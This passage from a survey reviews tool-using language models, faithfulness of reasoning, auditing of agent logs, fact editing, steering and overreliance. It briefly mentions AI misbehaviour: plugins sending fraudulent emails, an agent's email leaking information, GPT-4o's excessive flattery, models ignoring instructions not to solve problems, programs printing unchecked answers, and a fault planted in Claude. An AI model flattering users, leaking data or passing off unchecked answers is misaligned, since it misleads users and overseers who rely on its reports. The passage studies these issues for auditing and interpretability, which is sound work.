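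The formula uses the lower of the first two losses because the call itself can be a hint. The text "400 / 1400" might by itself make a percentage more likely. If the call alone had lowered the loss to 1.5, the gain from the result would have been only 0.8, and the program would have dropped the call.

A tool's result can help the model predict text even if the call makes no sense. On a page headed "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success" and got a passage about a 1971 single by the band April Wine. This call scored 0.92. The researchers considered a calendar call on a page about an Easter egg hunt useful, but it scored only 0.33. More than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calls to the calculator.

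Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in it. When the resulting model, Toolformer, starts a call, a program pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
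| Word problems (SVAMP) | 5.2 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Missing facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Questions about dates | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

With a calculator, Toolformer easily beat GPT-3, a model about 25 times its size, on math word problems. GPT-3 did better on trivia, where Toolformer could make only one search and couldn't rephrase it if the results were poor. Toolformer also couldn't use one tool's result as the input to another, so it couldn't look up today's date and then use it to search for a footballer's current team.

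Some of the records that Toolformer leaves are more useful than others. Anyone can check a division by repeating it, but to fill in missing facts Toolformer nearly always used the question-answering system, which is another language model. The record shows that "New Haven" came from that system, so explaining the answer requires explaining a second model.

The researchers also made Toolformer more likely to call a tool. It started a call whenever the token that opens one was among its ten most likely next tokens, not only when it was the most likely. On one set of questions, this raised the share with a call from 8.5 to 100 per cent. Someone reading the record of calls might think the model had needed help with every question, when the setting had caused most of the calls.

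### Thoughts between actions

In *ReAct* (2022), Yao, Zhao and colleagues had already tried a design that lets a model call tools several times in a row. They gave PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, a few examples in which written thoughts alternate with actions. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, a model might write that it needs the year The Shins formed, then search for the band. A program returns the first five sentences of the band's Wikipedia article as an "observation". The model writes another thought, searches for Paramore, and then answers.

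ReAct scored 60.9 per cent on Fever, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, while an ordinary chain of thought scored 56.3. ReAct did slightly worse on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more articles, with 27.4 per cent against 29.4. Combining ReAct with a majority vote over several chains of thought gave the best results, 64.6 per cent on Fever and 35.1 on HotpotQA.

Yao and colleagues also read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts, half right and half wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56 per cent of the failures with a chain of thought and none with ReAct. Faulty reasoning caused 47 per cent of ReAct's failures, often because the model kept repeating the same step, and useless search results caused another 23 per cent. Among the correct answers, 14 per cent of the chains of thought contained something invented, compared with 6 per cent for ReAct, but these percentages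 represent only seven and three answers.

According to Yao and colleagues, people can readily see which information came from the model and which came from outside, and can read the thoughts to learn why the model acted as it did. The first claim is sound, because the Wikipedia program supplies the observations and the model can't alter them. The second is doubtful because, as with any chain of thought, the written thoughts may not reflect the model's actual reasons. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) also found that ReAct's success in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from mixing thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts said. The paper measured performance, not faithfulness, but if a thought's content hardly affects how well the model does, it is probably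 a poor guide to why the model took the next action.

### Letting a program work out the answer

A model can also write a whole program and leave the answer to other software. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, give the example of a bakery that bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. A chain of thought calculated 200 − 132 − 6 and concluded that 62 loaves were left. The arithmetic is right, so a calculator would have agreed. The mistake was to subtract the returned loaves instead of adding them. A correct program might look like this:

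| Line of the program | Value |
|---|---|
| baked = 200 | 200 |
| sold = 93 + 39 | 132 |
| returned = 6 | 6 |
| left = baked − sold + returned | 74 |

A reader can fully explain how this program produces the answer. The interpreter, which is the software that runs the program, follows the four lines and does nothing else. Changing 93 to 83 in the second line would give 84, and a reader can work that out without using the model.

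The step from the question to the program has no such explanation. The four lines don't show why the model wrote a plus sign before "returned". If it had written a minus sign, the interpreter would have produced 62, and the program would have explained that wrong answer just as faithfully. A reader could catch the error, but only by understanding the question independently.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made the translation of a question into code easier to check. Their model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes English comments beside the code. The comments note which earlier answers each part depends on and which words in the question support it. But nothing forces the comments and the code to agree, so a comment could mention adding two numbers while the code subtracts them. Lyu and colleagues guarantee only that the answer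 comes from running the program, and concede that the translation into code "is still opaque".

Programs usually improved accuracy too. These are some of the results from Lyu and colleagues, who used OpenAI's Codex for both methods:

| Questions | Chain of thought (%) | Program and solver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| Working out dates | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Family relationships (CLUTRR) | 48.5 | 58.9 |
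| Plans for a kitchen robot (SayCan) | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| General knowledge in several steps (StrategyQA) | 72.5 | 63.0 |

When Codex wrote the same kind of program but had to work out the answer itself, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 percentage points, so the interpreter clearly did work that the model could not do reliably. In Gao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, programs got 72.0 per cent of answers right and chains of thought got 65.6. The gap was much larger when they replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Programs then got 61.2 per cent right and chains of thought only 23.1. In 16 of the 25 cases the researchers examined, the written reasoning was almost the same as with the small numbers, so most of the trouble was in the arithmetic. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), which tested a similar method on mathematical and financial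 questions, reports an average gain of around 12 per cent.

StrategyQA is the exception in the table, partly because Codex made many syntax errors in Datalog, the language it had to use. The questions also depend more on knowledge than on calculation. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, a solver compares two densities, but the model supplies both from memory. In one case the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success. The answer followed from the recorded steps, but one of them was the false statement that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India.

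Later work with solvers has the same limit. *Logic-LM* (2023) translates logic puzzles into formal statements, and guarantees its reasoning only if the translation is correct. For *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of logic problems in Chinese, two models translate each problem independently, then the translations go through several rounds of checking and a review by human experts. The paper still warns that both models could misread a problem in the same way. Software engineers test a program against its specification, but here the specification is a paragraph of ordinary language that somebody has to interpret.

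### Programs that print an answer the model already had

A program can also be perfectly faithful and explain almost nothing. If a model works out in its reasoning that 74 loaves are left and then writes a program with the single line "answer = 74", running it will give 74. The program accurately records the source of the final answer, but it leaves out the calculation that produced the number.

Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, told three open reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, planning and logic problems and not to solve the problems themselves. In 85 per cent of 2,000 attempts, the model did at least some of the solving in its reasoning anyway. Another language model labelled the attempts, and in a check its labels matched a person's on 103 of 110 paragraphs.

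Most of this effort had no effect on the result, because the program usually calculated the answer from scratch. But 163 programs, 9 per cent of those that ran, took some or all of the answer from the reasoning. Of these, 47 simply printed it, including 40 from one model on one type of problem. Nineteen programs printed a wrong answer from the reasoning. When the answer in the reasoning was wrong, programs that did their own search found the correct one 32 per cent of the time.

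A test of the final answers wouldn't reveal whether a solver had checked them. All 26 programs that printed a correct answer passed, although no solver had checked any of them. Someone who trusted these answers because "a program worked it out" would have had no better evidence than a chain of thought provides.

Amonkar and colleagues replaced the times, names and other values in the problem with placeholders, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. In the bakery problem, the model would see "N1 loaves" instead of "200 loaves", so it could not work out 74 and would have to write down the relationship between the numbers. This removed 97 per cent of the solving from the reasoning without lowering accuracy, while a warning in the prompt removed only about a quarter. The method works only where the values can be separated from the rest of the problem, and the researchers tested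 it on just two kinds of scheduling problem. The placeholders ensure that the program contains a method and not just an answer, but they leave the translation step as obscure as before.

### From plugins to agents

Most people first encountered tool use in a product. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced a web browser, a code interpreter and connections to twelve outside services, including Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram. At first only a small group of users had access. The system put a description of each plugin in the prompt, and the model wrote a call to use one. OpenAI said that references from plugins would let users double-check the model's accuracy. It also warned of new dangers. Its testers had found ways for plugins without safeguards to send fraudulent emails.

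The outside services were not an immediate success. Willison (2023), a software developer, noted in June that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that plugins lacked "product market fit". Willison used the browser and the code interpreter every day, but none of the others. The idea of connecting models to outside tools lasted much longer than the plugins. Also in June, OpenAI gave developers a standard way to have its models call functions in their own software. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data.

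LLMs now commonly use tools, especially in agents, systems that carry out a task through many actions with little supervision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey that cites Toolformer and ReAct among the early work, describes agents that search, run code, operate websites and pass work to each other. It defines an agent's trace as everything used or produced during a run, including instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls, results and messages.

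### What a log explains

Toolformer's single call is easy to read, but a log of 5,000 agent calls would take a reviewer about 28 hours at 20 seconds per call. The research group METR had to work from a very large number of messages between agents for its August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI's agents.

Long logs can still omit what an investigator needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) imagines that a company's agent sends an email, and the recipient reports the next day that it disclosed information it shouldn't have. An investigator would have to find out where the information came from and whether anybody had approved the message. The paper argues that in most deployed systems the investigator couldn't answer confidently, because the logs often omit or barely record approvals, retries and handovers between agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment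 in which researchers ran existing logs through a program that checks for broken rules. Because the logs rarely included approvals and never included times, the program could only flag risky types of action and couldn't enforce rules that depend on what had happened earlier.

Better record-keeping would fix these gaps, but the important step can still be hard to find in a complete log. On Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs by groups of agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for the failure in only 14.2 per cent of cases. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) reports that leading models were also unreliable at diagnosing failures in another set of human-annotated logs. Newer models may do better, but a company that plans to have one model read another's log should test how often the model reading the log is right.

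Other researchers try to reduce what people have to read. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, point out that a reviewer who can see every event must still work out which ones matter to a particular conclusion. Their system turns the log into a graph that links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. A reviewer who doubts one figure in an analysis can follow its links and ignore the rest of the session. Like citations, the links don't show that a file led the agent to make the claim.

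What counts as an explanation also depends on the question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to handle a customer's reservation. An auditor might ask where the agent got the reservation number, or which company policy justified the choice of tool. The paper proposes a method that looks for different evidence in the log for each question, without access to the model's parameters.

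The reservation number is much easier to trace than the policy. If the same string of characters appears in an earlier message from the customer and nowhere else, the agent almost certainly copied it from there. The policy, however, may have been in the agent's instructions without affecting what it did. To find out, an auditor could run the agent again from the same point without the policy and see whether it still chose that tool. Because models pick their tokens partly at random, the agent might act differently even if nothing had changed, so the auditor would need to run both versions many times to explain a single call.

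## How do the remedies compare when tried on the same problem?

Rerunning an agent many times to explain one call is a lot of work, and a company might reasonably ask whether something easier would solve its actual problem. Several studies since 2023 have tried different remedies on the same task and compared the results. Most measured accuracy or control, so a remedy could get the best results without helping anyone understand the model better.

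### Who is married to the prime minister?

ROME and similar editors change a fact by altering the model's parameters, and the edited model can usually repeat the new fact. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested edited models with questions whose answers depend on the new fact. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too, from Carrie Johnson to Akshata Murty.

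Most of the questions use invented facts and take two to four steps. One asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters:

| Step | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Creator of WALL-E | Andrew Stanton | James Watt (edited) |
| Creator's employer | Pixar | University of Glasgow |
| Employer's headquarters | Emeryville | Beijing (edited) |

The researchers used only cases where GPT-J could already recall the unedited facts, such as Watt's employer. To answer "Beijing", the model has to combine two new facts with one it had before.

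Zhong and colleagues compared the editors with MeLLo, a memory outside the model. MeLLo leaves the model's parameters unchanged and stores the new facts as a list of sentences. For the WALL-E question, the model first writes a subquestion about who created WALL-E and answers "Andrew Stanton". A search program then fetches the most relevant sentence from the list, which names James Watt. The model is prompted to check whether the two conflict and, if so, to follow the sentence. The next subquestion is about Watt's employer. No sentence on the list is relevant to it, so the model keeps its own answer.

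These are the results for GPT-J in per cent, with edits made for one case at a time. All the methods let the model write out its reasoning.

| Method | New facts recalled | Multi-step questions right |
|---|---|---|
| No edit (original answers) | – | 39.5 |
| Further training on the new facts | 46.9 | 1.4 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 11.8 |
| MeLLo (outside memory) | – | 38.9 |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could recall every separate fact it needed in 91.3 per cent of cases, so it failed mainly at combining them. With the outside memory, GPT-J did almost as well on the new questions as on the original ones.

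The memory also has limits. When the list held the edits for 3,000 cases at once, GPT-J's score fell to 14.2 per cent, though MEMIT's fell to 5.4. GPT-3.5, a stronger model, did much better, at least with real changes. With all the edits on the list, it got 85.5 per cent right on a set of 1,868 cases drawn from changes to the database Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023. The scoring was generous, since a case counted as correct if the model answered any one of three wordings of the question correctly. *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter measure that also checks the intermediate answers, because a model can name the right city after naming the wrong employer.

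Zhong and colleagues corrected the benchmark in September 2024 after finding that some cases contradicted each other, and researchers still use it. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses it to compare a newer editor with ROME and MEMIT. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates questions in which the edited fact comes first from those in which it comes second.

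MQuAKE measures whether changing a fact also changes the answers that depend on it. The outside memory clearly did better on this test, and a person can also read its list and delete an entry. ROME's failure on the WALL-E question counts against ROME, but it is only weak evidence against studying how models store facts. ROME grew out of such a study, yet Hase and colleagues had found that where a fact is stored hardly predicted where an edit would succeed. Explaining the failure would require knowing how GPT-J combines facts, which is a question for interpretability research.

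### Studying for the exam or bringing the book

A company with a thousand new documents can either train its model further on them, which developers call fine-tuning, or let the model look them up. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compares the first method to a student who studies a textbook before an exam, and the second to a student who has the book only during the exam.

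The researchers tested three open models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages, and the researchers checked them by hand. They used the same passages for training and for retrieval. Each question had four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent.

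| Model | No help | Trained on the passages | Trained on paraphrases too | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Training on the passages alone helped two of the models slightly and made Llama 2 less accurate than random guessing. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added paraphrases, up to ten for each passage. This fits the theory that a model has trouble with facts that appear only once in its training data. All three models did worse with training and retrieval together than with retrieval alone.

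The test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage, and the search only had to find it. On existing exam questions in five subjects, including anatomy and prehistory, the gains were smaller. Mistral's score in anatomy rose from 55.6 per cent to 68.1 with retrieval and to 57.0 with training. Retrieval scored higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons on these subjects, but Ovadia and colleagues report its score with whichever number of passages worked best. That number followed no clear pattern, so someone who had to choose it in advance would probably get a slightly lower score.

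The study also tested only one kind of training, in which the model keeps predicting the next token of the documents. Training the model to answer questions about them might have worked better. A year later, *FineTuneBench* (2024) still called it unclear how much knowledge fine-tuning can add.

Ovadia and colleagues measured accuracy and nothing else, so retrieval earned no extra points for giving the reader a passage to open.

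### Asking for the Golden Gate Bridge

Anthropic showed that one feature affected what Claude wrote by strengthening it until Claude claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. But a user could also have asked Claude to talk about the bridge, so the experiment didn't establish that strengthening features was a good way to control Claude. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared strengthening features with asking the model directly, for 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma models.

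Each method had to work a concept into the replies to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave every reply a score of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and being fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, as when an otherwise perfect reply never mentions the bridge. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing would get 0.5.

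| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both tasks. Its steering came close to prompting on the smaller model but fell well behind on the larger one, which was better at following prompts.

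The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was almost useless for steering. Li and colleagues had seen a milder version of this gap with LLaMA. Probes don't always detect well, however. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, found that common ways of probing for truth gave no reliable direction that carried over to new settings, and in some settings did worse than asking the model.

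The sparse autoencoder did badly at both tasks, but the comparison was uneven. The probes and the other trained methods learned from 144 labelled examples for each concept, while the autoencoder relied on features it had found without labels and on descriptions written by another language model. When Wu and colleagues used the examples to pick a better feature for each concept, the autoencoder's detection score rose to 0.917, though its steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. They accept that bad descriptions explain at least part of its poor performance.

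Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better descriptions of features. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. After some filtering, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, these features steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting.

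This is an improvement, but on an easier test. Wu and colleagues fixed the list of concepts in advance, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose pairs of features and tags that already matched well. The result shows that some features steer well if somebody labels them properly, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for whatever concept a user wants.

Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, because developers train models to follow instructions. This would not matter to a user who only wants a poem about baseball. They admit that steering is "controlled damage" to the model and so less useful in a product. But steering can help researchers test a feature's label, which prompting cannot do. If strengthening the "baseball" feature makes the model write about baseball, that is good evidence that the label correctly describes the feature's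 effect.

### Fourteen moons

People also need help deciding whether to believe an answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people each judged whether 20 claims were true. The claims, half of them false, came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool the reader.

Sixteen people saw only the claims. Other groups of 16 saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for three of the groups.

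| Help | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 61 | 49 | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73 | 79 | 54 | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74 | 87 | 35 | 1.01 |

Overall, the explanations helped as much as the passages and took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than people with no help. Researchers call this overreliance. Many participants wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they went along with it because they knew nothing about the subject. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time, so people who read its explanations would have been right slightly more often if they had agreed with it on every claim.

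Whether explanations beat passages depends on how often the model is right. If $q$ is that share and people behave as they did in this experiment, the two kinds of help are equally good when

$87q + 35(1 - q) = 79q + 54(1 - q)$

which gives a $q$ of about 0.70. For a model that was right 95 per cent of the time, people would score about 84 per cent with explanations and 78 per cent with passages. Better models therefore strengthen the case for explanations on average, but they do nothing for the person who happens to get one of the wrong ones. People might also check less as they grew used to a model being right.

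Showing ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but accuracy was no better than with the passages alone. The arguments were sometimes poor. For example, one true claim was that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by pointing out that Neptune had 14 known moons, which supports the claim. Showing the passages with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation also reduced overreliance, but again accuracy was no better than with the passages alone.

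Sixteen people is a small group, and the claims were unusually hard. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a made-up model called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

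Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. That is a better result for sources than one might have expected, because people could have taken a link as a sign of quality without opening it. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

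Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Because there were only three, something else about those questions may have contributed. If the effect is real, a model that learned to write more consistent explanations without getting more answers right would make mistakes that are harder to notice.

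Both studies use "explanation" to mean reasons for believing an answer, and Kim and colleagues say explicitly that these reasons need not describe how the model arrived at it. The experiments therefore show that a plausible explanation can mislead people, as Jacovi and Goldberg had feared in their example of the judge, but they don't test whether a faithful one would help. Schwartz might have learned from a faithful account of "Varghese" that ChatGPT was assembling a typical case name instead of recalling a real case, which would have warned him.

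### Does interpretability have to win?

Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, believes interpretability needs contests of this kind. He makes his case in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a comic rap he wrote after Jørgensen and Hansen's paper appeared. One verse mocks sparse autoencoders and the other the causal methods he works on himself.

Potts thinks the Golden Gate demonstration led researchers to commit to autoencoders before anybody had compared them with prompting. In his view, they paid little attention to early negative results, then irrationally abandoned the method when influential supporters turned against it. He argues that a benchmark gives unknown researchers with good ideas some chance of being heard in a field where popular groups otherwise get attention whatever they do. He also thinks cost should count. AxBench took its autoencoders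 from a much larger collection released by Google, and Potts estimates that retraining the whole collection would cost more than $200,000 in computing. He writes that training thousands of tiny supervised models is in many respects cheaper than training one large autoencoder.

Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic disagree. As Potts summarises their position, the field is still working out its goals, so researchers should be free to explore without fixed measures of success. Potts shares some of their worry, since benchmarks can encourage people to keep adjusting old ideas. But in linguistics, where he started out, he has watched one research programme remain a "program" for more than 30 years. He adds that his group built AxBench in a few months with very little money, and that a company like Anthropic could make a new benchmark every week if the old one became a constraint.

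Yogesh's blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more strongly. It responds to the decision by Nanda's team at Google DeepMind to judge its work by progress on practical tasks. Yogesh distinguishes success at understanding a model from success at changing what it does. Looking inside a model takes extra work, and a researcher who does it must compete with people who simply write a better prompt. If only the winners continue, the research that improved task scores will survive, and findings that taught people something about the model may disappear.

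Yogesh's main example is Anthropic's method of turning activations into paragraphs, which he thinks may fail both as a practical tool and as a way to understand the mechanism. He is right that nobody can trace a sentence of the explanation to a particular part of the activations, and that the explanation can include things that aren't in them. But the method did help AI agents find a fault that researchers had trained into Claude, which is a practical success even if the method falls short of explaining the mechanism.

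Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what a researcher has claimed. A claim that features are a good way to control a model should be tested against prompting, and AxBench is strong evidence against that claim for the autoencoders it tested. Prompting is irrelevant to the claim that a certain feature represents baseball, which should be tested by changing the feature on texts that nobody used to choose the label and checking whether the effect is what the label predicts.

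Even when researchers don't use benchmarks, their claims to understand a model need tests that could prove them wrong. Potts notes that a sufficiently powerful method can find apparent structure even in a network with random parameters. His group therefore runs its methods on random networks for comparison, and checks whether the structure it finds in a trained model carries over to new cases.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, also defends the field's practical record. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new attribution method to design a better image classifier. He compares engineers who see no need for theories of AI to epidemiologists who see no need for genetics. He finds it harder to answer the charge that interpretability has not made AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour,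 and the company fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit for flattery, and the fix did not require one.

Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams of people and AI systems trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.
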